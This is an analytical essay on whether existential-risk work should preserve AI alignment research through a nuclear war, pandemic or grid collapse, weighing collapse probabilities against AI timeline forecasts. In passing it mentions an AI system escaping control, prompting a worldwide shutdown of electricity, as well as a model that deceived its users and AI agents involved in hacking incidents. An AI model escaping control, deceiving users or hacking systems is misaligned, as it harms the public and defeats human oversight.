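# Should existential-risk work hedge across catastrophes? Preparing AI safety research to survive a disaster

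## The question and the argument for preparing

Existential-risk researchers study events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and look for ways to make them less likely. The risks they study include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues noted in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) that AI received more money than any other existential risk from the philanthropies close to the field, although biosecurity received more than AI from all sources combined.

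Work on AI safety depends on power grids, computer chips, universities and salaries. A large nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could take these away before the work is finished. Some people in the field have asked whether they should prepare for such a disaster, so that their research could continue through it or a later generation could resume it. Preparation takes money and time that could go to AI safety directly, so the dispute is largely about priorities.

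### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be one example. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, defines the term as a near-total loss of value. Under either definition, a disaster can kill billions of people without being existential.

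A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, but humanity may survive it and recover. The standard example is a nuclear war in which burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that plans for the food shortages this would cause, considers a severe case of 150 million tonnes of soot. In its *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal*, it estimated that this much soot would cut calories from crops by about 80 to 90 per cent.

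Collapse is the loss, across most of the world and for years or longer, of industry, large-scale government and long-distance trade. The definition in *Civilizational collapse*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, is somewhat wider, since a drastic fall in population is enough to meet it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and much of the debate about hedging has taken place on its forum.)

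Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a pandemic could cause a collapse. Staff at power companies stop coming to work because of illness, fear, quarantine or death. Over some weeks, small blackouts accumulate because nobody repairs storm damage in time. Supply and demand on the grid then fall out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few workers remain to restart them. Telephones, water supply and fuel extraction fail next, as does the transport needed to bring spare parts for the grid. People leave the cities in search of food, and society splits into smaller and smaller groups. The paper distinguishes the loss of industry from the loss of cities and of cooperation beyond the clan. The first can happen without the second, and the interventions it examines are meant to prevent the second if industry is lost.

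A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. The philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable collapse among the three main types of existential catastrophe.

The AI transition is the period in which people build AI systems that outperform them at nearly all intellectual work, and either gain reliable control of those systems or fail to. A company whose AI systems did most of the work designing their successors would be well into it. The transition ends safely only once people have reliable control, so a collapse could still interrupt it after the first of these systems are built.

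Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. One current example is Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a document setting out the values the company wants the model to have. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, connects this approach with how language models learn. They pick up a good deal about human values from training on vast quantities of human writing, and a written constitution can build on that. This kind of alignment research is therefore closely tied to language models.

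Research capacity consists of the people, recorded knowledge, unwritten skill, tools and institutions that a field needs to make progress. A team investigating why a model deceived its users relies on published papers, its members' unwritten know-how, many specialised chips and an employer's funding. A disaster could destroy some of these and spare others. For example, the papers might survive in a library after everyone who knew how to apply them had died.

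### Three proposals under one name

In finance a hedge is an investment that pays off when the main plan fails. People who discuss hedging in existential-risk work may have any of three proposals in mind:

- (a) Moving prevention effort: taking money and people from AI safety and using them to make other catastrophes less likely.
- (b) General resilience: helping society as a whole to keep its food, power, communication and government working in a disaster, or to restore them afterwards.
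- (c) Protecting the alignment field: keeping its knowledge, and if possible its researchers, safe through a disaster.

To see the differences, suppose the northern nuclear powers fight a war that destroys most large cities in North America, Europe and Russia, but no warhead falls on the southern hemisphere. Nearly all the leading AI laboratories are gone. Harvests fail across the north. Australia, New Zealand and Argentina are colder and have lost most of their foreign trade, but their towns are intact.

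Before the war, prevention efforts would have focused on arms control, crisis communication and better warning systems. Successful prevention benefits everyone alive, most of all the people in the target cities, but in this case it has failed and leaves the survivors nothing. Denkenberger and colleagues say preventing nuclear war would be the best outcome, but they do not consider it neglected. People have worked on it for decades, and by their account it already receives the equivalent of billions of dollars a year. A few million dollars moved from AI safety would be a small addition.

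Resilience measures help when prevention has failed. The best measures depend on the country. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers on catastrophic risk, suggest that many nations should develop foods they can produce with little sunlight, while New Zealand and Australia might concentrate on keeping transport, energy and manufacturing going without world trade. The charity ALLFED has drafted national response plans for the United States, Australia and Argentina. Physical protection is expensive. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that hardening the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and that doing the same worldwide would cost around $100 billion. They favour cheaper measures, such as plans for farming without industry and a shielded network of shortwave radios that governments could use to coordinate and to tell people that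 a plan exists. Planning costs little by comparison. In *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food*, the charity asked for about $80,000 to fund one full-time post, with support, on ways to protect vital workers in a pandemic. All these measures would benefit the populations of the surviving countries and whoever is left in the north. AI safety would benefit only as a side effect, because a country with electricity and universities can employ researchers.

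Protecting the alignment field means buying much narrower things, such as storing copies of the research in advance in, say, Argentina and New Zealand, and moving some researchers there as the danger grows. *Relocation triggers*, which is advice for the general reader, recommends something similar for individuals: agree in advance on warning signs, leave high-risk cities when those signs appear, perhaps for the southern hemisphere, and return if the danger passes. A plan for the field would apply this to a chosen list of people, who would benefit at once. Anyone else would benefit only if advanced AI returned and the old research helped to control it, and those people may not be born for a century.

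The proposals also interact. Researchers who have to grow their own food have little time for mathematics, so protecting the field depends on some general resilience. But if resilience works so well that Australian universities are teaching again within a year, much of the research survives on their servers and in their staff's memories without any special effort.

### Where the proposal came from

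The comparison between disaster preparation and AI safety is older than the plan to protect alignment research. *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods than AI now?* (Denkenberger, October 2017) presented cost-effectiveness estimates for preparing against nuclear winter and similar agricultural disasters, mostly through planning and research on foods that need little or no sunlight. In November 2019 Ross Tieman, his colleague at ALLFED, posted a second comparison, for the loss of electricity and industry. It became a journal article in 2021. Denkenberger and colleagues chose AI as the comparison because researchers considered it the greatest existential risk, and because estimates of value to the far future mean little to most readers without a familiar reference point. The article's models favoured early spending on resilience over further spending on AI safety. Two of its four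 authors worked for a charity that does such preparation, so the inputs deserve a close look.

All of this concerned the resilience of society in general. The best-known version of the proposal to protect the alignment field is the forum post *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, published on 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its author, writing as A_donor, described it as a shallow look at the question and said that recent events had made an earlier start desirable. A_donor proposed storing existing research in many places and preparing havens where researchers could live and keep working after a disaster. A_donor also appealed for founders, offered seed money, and thought that people who were not already training as researchers should do most of the work.

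A_donor was also optimistic because building powerful AI takes a great deal of capital and industry, whereas basic alignment theory needs little more than trained people and paper. A collapse might therefore delay powerful AI by decades or centuries while some of the theory advanced. This claim is about how to use the time after a disaster and gives nobody a reason to want one. The argument for preparing does not depend on it.

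In the same period, commenters on *Accrue nuclear dignity points*, a post about personal preparation for nuclear war, disagreed about what to save. One said that the survival of alignment researchers mattered to everyone. Another expected better results from saving information and insights than from saving individuals, partly because the same effort could preserve other knowledge that would help with recovery.

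### The argument in five premises

Nobody in these early discussions set the reasoning out in full. The case for protecting the alignment field needs five premises:

1. A collapse could come before the AI transition is safely over.
2. The survivors or their descendants would in time build advanced AI again.
3. Much alignment research would otherwise disappear, and its loss would make the second attempt more dangerous.
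4. People can preserve the research, or the ability to do it, at modest cost.
5. Doing so achieves more than the next unit of direct work on AI safety.

The first premise can hold even if nuclear war and AI are related dangers. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse* opens with a scenario in which a country that is behind in the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear. The war escalates, a severe nuclear winter follows, and world population falls below one billion. In this scenario the approach of advanced AI causes the collapse, so short timelines to AI would not remove the risk.

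The third premise requires both that the research could be lost and that it would be useful to a later civilisation. Losing it would do little harm if that civilisation had different machines to which the research didn't apply. Even extremely valuable research needs no protection if copies of it are everywhere.

The first four premises combine by multiplication. Let *c* be the chance of a collapse before the transition is safely over, *r* the chance that advanced AI then returns, *l* the chance that the research would otherwise be missing when people need it, and *s* the chance that a preservation project gets it to them. Let *d* be the amount by which having the research lowers the risk of existential catastrophe in the second attempt. Each quantity assumes that the ones before it have come true. The expected benefit of the project is

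*B* = *c* × *r* × *l* × *s* × *d*.

If, for illustration, *c* is 5 per cent, *r* is 80 per cent, *l* is 70 per cent, *s* is 50 per cent and *d* is two percentage points, their product is 0.00028, a reduction in existential risk of about 3 in 10,000. A sceptic who accepts the other figures but puts *d* at a fifth of a percentage point, because the research would be out of date, gets a tenth of the benefit. Because the figures are multiplied, one weak premise can shrink the benefit this much even if the others are strong. The fifth premise compares *B* with a rival use of the same money. If the project costs $10 million, the premise holds only if another $10 million of ordinary AI safety work would lower existential risk by less than about 3 in 10,000.

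The figures are not independent, because they all depend on how severe the collapse is. After a mild collapse, civilisation would probably recover, but the research would probably survive without help. A very severe one would destroy the research and might also prevent anyone from ever building computers again. Preservation helps most in between, when the collapse is severe enough to wipe out a small specialised field but civilisation still recovers. So *c* depends mainly on the chance of a collapse in that middle range, which is smaller than the chance of any collapse.

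The other two proposals require much less to be true. Moving effort into preventing nuclear war is justified if such a war is a real possibility and extra work lowers its probability enough to do more good than the same effort would in AI safety. The size of the benefit can depend on whether survivors would build AI again or find any use for old papers, but the case for prevention does not require either. General resilience work is justified if a disaster is likely enough, the measures are cheap and effective, and they compare favourably with direct work. It saves lives in the present generation even if the disaster comes after the AI transition.

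The second premise can affect the value of resilience and the value of protecting the field in opposite ways. Denkenberger and colleagues list reasons why civilisation might fail to recover, including depleted supplies of easily reached fuel, a less stable climate and the permanent loss of technical knowledge. If they are right to worry, resilience becomes more valuable because it may prevent a permanent collapse, while an archive of alignment research becomes less valuable because there may never be anyone to use it.

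## How likely a collapse is before advanced AI arrives

The first premise depends on whether the next collapse comes before the AI transition is safely over. If the transition ends first, a plan to carry alignment research through a collapse would be useful only if a setback followed the transition.

### The race between two dates

Suppose that the chance of a collapse is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year without a collapse is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *T* times, which for small *h* is very nearly exp(−*hT*). So the chance that collapse comes first is

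*c* = 1 − exp(−*hT*),

where *c* is the first factor in the product that gave the expected benefit of a preservation project. While *hT* is small, *c* is roughly *h* times *T*, and halving the wait halves the chance.

Published values for *h* are scarce. Denkenberger and colleagues needed one for each of their two models. The first model, which mostly uses Denkenberger's own inputs, has a mean of 0.3 per cent a year for a near-total loss of industry worldwide. The second, with inputs from his co-author Anders Sandberg, has a mean of 0.09 per cent. For waits of 2, 4 and 24 years, which roughly span the AI forecasts discussed below, the formula gives these chances:

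| Years until the transition | *c* at 0.09% a year | *c* at 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 24 | 2.1% | 6.9% |

Loss of industry is only a rough proxy for collapse. Some of these events would leave governments standing, so counting them all overstates the risk of collapse. The paper also leaves out disasters that block sunlight as well as disabling industry, including nuclear winter, which understates the risk. The inputs are also judgements. The authors knew of no quantitative estimates for an industry-halting pandemic or a global cyberattack, and Denkenberger's range for *h* is 0.01 to 1 per cent a year, or 0.04 to 3.9 per cent over four years.

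The worked example of the expected benefit assumed that *c* was 5 per cent. At an annual risk of 0.3 per cent, *c* would reach that level only if advanced AI were about 17 years away, and at 0.09 per cent, about 57 years away. If advanced AI is two years away, the higher rate makes *c* 0.6 per cent, and the benefit in the example falls from about 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100,000.

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

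Forecasts of *T* moved sharply in November 2026 because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examine internal data and interview staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

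Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed by a large amount. They define this as the point at which a company would rather use AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

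These dates have changed repeatedly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in one revision.

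Other forecasters give later dates. In July 2026, the list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

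The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May, is the latest of the main forecasts. The median expert on its panel named 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) named 2047. The survey defines AGI as a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast year assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the overall chance of AGI reaches one half in the later 2050s, if the panel's medians are treated as a single person's forecast.

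Both ends of this range are open to doubt. The forecasts for 2027 lean on evidence from one company, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that from June to October, the length of research tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete in real work grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. The later dates are doubtful partly because the Institute's survey came before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general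 public had underestimated progress most. That record makes 2050 look late as a median, but it doesn't justify confidence in 2027, because forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right that the last few kinds of work will take decades to automate.

The chance that a collapse comes before advanced AI depends more on the spread of forecast arrival dates for AI than on any median. Suppose somebody gives an 80 per cent chance to a two-year wait and a 20 per cent chance to a 24-year wait. If the chance of collapse is 0.3 per cent a year, the overall chance that it comes first is about 1.9 per cent, three times what the two-year wait alone would give. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 24-year wait, which the person considers unlikely.

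All these dates are also too early for the first premise, because they mark when powerful systems arrive rather than when people can reliably control them. If reliable control takes another three years, then even if powerful systems arrive in 2027, there are still about four years in which a collapse could interrupt the work.

### What a slowdown would add

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

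The actual interruptions were mostly short. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Even if such a pause delayed the whole field, it would add only about 0.01 percentage points to *c* at the higher rate. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause with no fixed end, and its effect depends on how long it lasts and whether competitors carry on. Progress did not obviously slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still collecting its data, and METR found development running at about twice its earlier speed.

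By contrast, a binding international halt that added ten years on top of two would raise *c* by about 0.9 percentage points at the lower rate and 2.9 at the higher. This assumes that *h* stays the same, but the reason for the delay would probably change it. Governments that had agreed on a halt might be less likely to fight each other. If a war delayed AI by cutting off the supply of chips, it would also raise the risk of something worse.

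### Nuclear war, pandemics and failing grids

Estimates for particular disasters provide a check on the two values for *h*. The best-known attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through several rounds of prediction and discussion over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Among other things, they estimated the chance that a given cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. For nuclear weapons, the median estimate was 4 per cent among superforecasters and 8 per cent among specialists. For engineered pathogens, the medians were 0.8 and 3 per cent.

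The nuclear figures average about 0.05 and 0.11 per cent a year over the 78 years to 2100, and the pandemic figures average about 0.01 and 0.04 per cent. Nobody in the tournament claimed that the risk would be even. If the danger is greatest in the next few decades, the near-term rates are higher than these averages.

Estimates for the outbreak of nuclear war are much larger, and they conflict. One model that Denkenberger and colleagues cite gives a mean of 1.7 per cent a year for full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Vasco Grilo, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024), puts the chance of any nuclear detonation in war at 1.31 per cent a year. He derived this from a January 2024 Metaculus forecast of 29 per cent before 2050, and the annual figure is close to the historical record of one year with wartime detonations in 79. The two estimates can't both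 be right, because a full-scale war between two particular countries can't be more likely than nuclear detonation in any war. The lower figure is better supported because it fits the record and covers more cases.

The natural threat to the power grid is a solar storm. In 1859 the Carrington event damaged telegraph lines and produced auroras visible in Cuba. A storm of that size today might disable grids at high latitudes, and with them perhaps a tenth of the world's electricity and industry. Denkenberger and colleagues list one estimate that such storms have about a 0.033 per cent chance of occurring each year, and another that they recur at least once a century, which is about thirty times as often. A third source gives 0.1 per cent a year for an eruption 20 times as powerful. This is higher than the lowest estimate for the smaller storm, so at least one of the figures must be badly wrong.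 The physical record may be a better guide. It contains evidence of two storms much stronger than the Carrington event in the past 2,000 years, or about one every thousand years.

No one knows whether a storm of that strength would stop industry everywhere, because no modern grid has been through one. For the smaller disaster, a loss of about a tenth of industry, the two models use mean probabilities of 3 and 0.4 per cent a year. The higher figure implies an 11 per cent chance within four years. A regional failure on this scale would be terrible, but most of the world's universities and data centres would keep running.

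The specialists' nuclear and pandemic rates, plus one extreme solar storm per thousand years, add up to about 0.25 per cent a year. The superforecasters' rates give about 0.16 per cent. Some of these disasters would not lead to a collapse. If half of them did, *h* would be between about 0.08 and 0.13 per cent, which is close to Sandberg's 0.09 per cent and well below Denkenberger's 0.3 per cent. Even if all of them did, *h* would be below Denkenberger's figure. It could reach 0.3 per cent if near-term rates were above these averages, or if causes without any estimate, such as a coordinated cyberattack, added enough risk.

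### Whether a nuclear war would cause a collapse

The likelihood of a collapse therefore depends largely on what follows a nuclear war. Grilo thinks a global collapse is very unlikely, based on his calculation of how much land a country could destroy in a first strike. The largest figure, for Russia, is about 65,000 square kilometres, which is 3.4 per cent of the world's urban land and smaller than Portugal. Even if a collapse did follow, he would expect a full recovery. Grilo is a contractor for ALLFED but presents the argument as his own view.

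People who study nuclear winter would answer that most of the harm happens outside the destroyed area. Soot cuts harvests even in countries that were not bombed. Some researchers expect that, if nobody has prepared, even 25 million tonnes of soot could kill about a billion people through famine and the disruption that comes with it. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that one or two weapons detonated at high altitude could also disable an entire country's electrical equipment. A reviewer of Grilo's essay listed other ways a war could lead to collapse, including the fall of major governments, disrupted fuel supplies, and the loss of important financial and transport centres.

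Grilo did estimate the effect on food, although his aim was to calculate the risk of extinction. His simulation works in four steps:

1. It draws a number of detonations. Given at least one, Metaculus forecasters gave a 39 per cent chance of more than a hundred and an 11 per cent chance of more than a thousand.
2. It draws the share of them aimed at cities and other civilian targets, which averages about 35 per cent.
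3. It converts the yield of those weapons into soot. The two research groups whose results he uses differ by a factor of nearly 70 on how much soot a given yield produces, so the simulation draws from a very wide distribution.
4. It counts the runs in which soot exceeds 84 million tonnes, the point at which he calculates that the world could no longer produce enough calories for everyone.

The result is a 4.22 per cent chance of too little food, given at least one detonation. Multiplying this by the chance of a detonation gives about 0.055 per cent a year, or 1.3 per cent over 24 years. The yearly figure is almost the same as the rate implied by the tournament's superforecasters, so two quite different methods give a chance of about one in 2,000 per year for a nuclear disaster of roughly this size.

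The disagreement is about Grilo's threshold of 84 million tonnes, which assumes that people share food fairly, eat the grain that now goes to livestock and waste nothing at home. He thinks other adaptations would make up for any failure to do so, and that most countries would manage the sharing within their own borders. But the threshold is global, and countries that import much of their food could starve well below it if exporters stopped selling abroad. The critics' case is strongest here, because trade is one of the first things a large war would interrupt, and Grilo says he did not explicitly assess such cascading effects. He objects that people who argue for extreme risk tend to fall back on poorly understood mechanisms once researchers find the better understood ones less dangerous. That is a fair objection to claims of extinction, but it is weaker against claims of collapse, because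 collapse would take less damage and the dependence of cities on fuel, electricity and imported food is well understood.

A global collapse, as defined here, is less likely than mass starvation, because a famine in importing countries could still leave Argentina or Australia with a working government, as in the war described earlier. But the alignment field is concentrated in countries that would be targets, so it could disappear in a war that left half the world's states standing. For a project that protects only the field, the relevant chance is that of losing the field, which is somewhat higher than the chance of a collapse. The same war would also destroy most of the companies that build advanced AI, which would delay the transition the research was meant for.

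### Why the two dates are not independent

In the formula, the yearly risk *h* does not depend on AI progress. If the risk changes over time, one has to replace *hT* with the sum of the yearly risks. Two years at 3 per cent a year are then almost as dangerous as 24 years at 0.3 per cent. A two-year wait for AI is as risky as a 24-year wait at the usual yearly risk only if the approach of AI multiplies that risk by about twelve.

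Cyberattack is one of several mechanisms that push in that direction. Denkenberger and colleagues counted coordinated attacks on many grids among the possible causes of a global loss of industry, and noted evidence that a computer virus had caused an outage in Ukraine. In 2026 autonomous AI agents were involved in several hacking incidents. Late that year, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that the government and eight large technology companies had urged a rapid change to new encryption. Keeping a continent's power stations off for months is still much harder than breaking into a computer, but an attacker needs fewer skilled people to do it as AI gets better at hacking.

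Engineered pandemics raise a similar worry, since AI systems could give advice that until now required trained specialists. Governments can respond with nucleic acid screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for parts of a dangerous pathogen. The United States adopted a national policy on such screening in November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

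War between great powers is harder to screen for. In the scenario mentioned earlier, a country that was falling behind attacked before its rival could build superintelligence. An announced date makes such an attack more tempting, because leaders who believe a rival will have a decisive advantage in 2027 have a reason to act in 2026. Denkenberger and colleagues mention an even more direct connection, in which a failing AI transition causes the collapse because people shut down the world's electricity themselves to stop an AI system that has escaped control.

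Nobody has measured how much all of this adds to *h*. The closest evidence is MIT's survey of 272 experts, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation (Slattery 2026, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*). A single cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would qualify. The survey therefore supports the view that the next few years will be turbulent, but it provides very little evidence about collapse.

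A twelvefold increase would need a specific reason, such as a crisis over AI between nuclear powers. An increase of two or three times is easier to believe, and would put the chance of a collapse within two years at 1.2 to 1.8 per cent with Denkenberger's rate and 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with Sandberg's. Short timelines therefore make the first premise less probable, but the drop is smaller than in the table.

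### How long preparation takes

A measure can help only with collapses that happen after it is ready. If it takes *L* years to set up, advanced AI is *T* years away, and the yearly risk is constant, the measure can cover about 1 − *L*/*T* of the total risk. If AI is two years away, a measure that takes one year covers half the risk and a measure that takes three covers none of it. If AI is 24 years away, the three-year measure covers seven-eighths. If the risk rises as AI approaches, the setup period misses a smaller share of the risk, because the early years are safer.

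Large physical projects can't be counted on within two years. Storing years' worth of food would take many years and raise prices for people who are already hungry. Hardening the world's power grids is too expensive to expect in that time.

Plans and instructions are much faster to prepare. Denkenberger and colleagues would begin by collecting directions for making hand tools and animal-drawn farm equipment, and giving them to some governments and to owners of shortwave radios that are disconnected from the grid. This costs very little, and a small team could probably do it in months. Governments could also write emergency messages in advance. In a pandemic, they would send the message when the first small blackouts appeared, advising people to store water before a larger one.

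The paper's proposed radio network is a bigger but still modest project. Ten transoceanic transmitters and 4,000 receivers would cost about $5 million. The receivers would be within a day's travel, without motor vehicles, of 80 per cent of the world's people. Such equipment is available today, so building the network in two years looks feasible if somebody pays for it promptly. Negotiating where city dwellers would go, and getting governments to commit to it, would probably take longer.

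For the alignment field, the fast measures include copying documents and agreeing on who would move and when, but not founding a research station abroad.

The slower measures matter most if AI turns out to be late. In the example with an 80 per cent chance of a two-year wait, a measure that takes two years to set up still covers about two-thirds of the total risk of collapse, because most of that risk comes from the case where AI is late. But slow measures, unlike fast ones, have a reason to wait until the end of 2028, when people will know much more about whether AI is late. A slow project begun then would be ready two years later than one begun now, and at the rates above, the chance of a collapse in those two extra years is between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent.

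## Whether survivors would build AI again, and how risky that would be

If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people, about eight million would survive. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that their descendants would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95 per cent. If he is right, the second premise is strong, and those descendants would one day face their own AI transition.

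### Why recovery is likely

Luisa Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, looked for reasons why technology might not recover after a collapse. Rodriguez examined a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants lose both industry and farming and return to hunting and gathering. To recover, they would need a second agricultural revolution and a second industrial one.

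Farming looks like the easier step, because people in several separate regions took it up within a few thousand years of one another, after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. That suggests farming needs little more than a stable climate.

Industrialisation has happened independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and historians disagree about how lucky that was. Some think Rome, or China under the Song dynasty, came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded experiment. A single case can't settle the matter, and there is only one because goods and ideas travelled so widely by the eighteenth century that the first industrial revolution would have spread before a second could start independently.

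Rodriguez treats industrialisation as a random event that is equally likely in every year. If Britain industrialised about when one should have expected, the average wait after the start of farming is roughly 10,000 years. If only one rerun of history in ten would have got there so early, the average is about 90,000 years. She then estimates how much the survivors' inheritance would speed things up:

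| What differs from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover objects | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors would make survivors about 2.7 to 90 times as fast as their ancestors. Dividing the two waiting times by this speed-up gives a recovery in 100 to 3,700 years if Britain was typical, and in 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was lucky. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that factor, survivors could be anywhere from half as fast as their ancestors to nine times as fast, and recovery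 would take roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years if Britain was typical.

A slow recovery gives natural disasters such as supervolcanoes more time to kill the survivors. If extinction and recovery each have a constant yearly chance, and take *e* and *t* years on average, then recovery comes first with probability *e* / (*e* + *t*). Rodriguez's results fit this formula. The long survival of the human genus suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, her recovery times give a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering first. The shorter record of our own species only makes it nearly certain that the risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that limit, the chance of recovering first could be as low as 32 per cent. This is a worst case, because according to the study that derived the limit, the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year.

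The population would recover much sooner than industry. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez calculated that a population reduced by 90 per cent would recover in about a century at the peak growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a rate she considered typical of farming societies. Recovery from a 99.9 per cent loss would take three times as long, because the population would have to grow a thousandfold instead of tenfold. She also expected the damage to be very uneven, so some countries might keep working governments and industry throughout. Her best guess was that recovery would take at most a couple of thousand years, far less than the slow end of her own ranges.

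### Reasons for doubt

Rodriguez wrote her draft between October 2019 and April 2020, and by the time she published it she had become more worried, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This casts doubt on the first step of the recovery, because her argument that farming would come back quickly depends on a favorable climate.

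There is probably enough accessible coal for a second industrial revolution, but a third or fourth might have to manage without. Miners have already taken much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Even so, North Antelope Rochelle, an American surface mine and the largest coal mine in the world, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could replace some coal wherever trees grow. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research and wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, has said that an industrial revolution without coal would be at best very difficult.

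Small populations can also lose vital skills. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and the skill stayed lost for generations. Builders mostly stopped building with concrete until 1824, although the Colosseum was still standing as an example. When only a few people learn a skill, perhaps none of them will equal the best teacher, and each generation then passes on a slightly worse version. Books are a partial safeguard. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. These libraries would preserve germ theory and crop rotation well, but much of what a surgeon or an experimental scientist knows is not in books.

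Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded work on global catastrophic risks, worries most about damage to science. Innovative research is concentrated in a limited number of places, where experienced scientists pass on unwritten skills to students. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall progress for decades or end scientific culture altogether. Past recoveries give little reassurance, because the world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed no more than about 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed far more, but it came before the rapid progress that a modern disaster would interrupt. Even so, Open Philanthropy considers a full recovery significantly more likely than not. Its standard for full recovery is also stricter than the second premise requires, because it includes social progress such as democracy and tolerance, which a brutal dictatorship would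 not need to build advanced AI.

The premise also requires more than Rodriguez's estimates cover. Factories and steam engines are enough for an industrial revolution, but advanced AI also needs computer chips and a great deal of electricity. The first time, people took about 250 years to get from the industrial revolution to advanced AI. A recovered civilisation might also choose not to build AI. Rodriguez doubts that a general rejection of technology could last, since every group of survivors would have to keep to it for centuries. A ban on AI alone would be easier to keep, because people could still use other technology, such as tractors and antibiotics.

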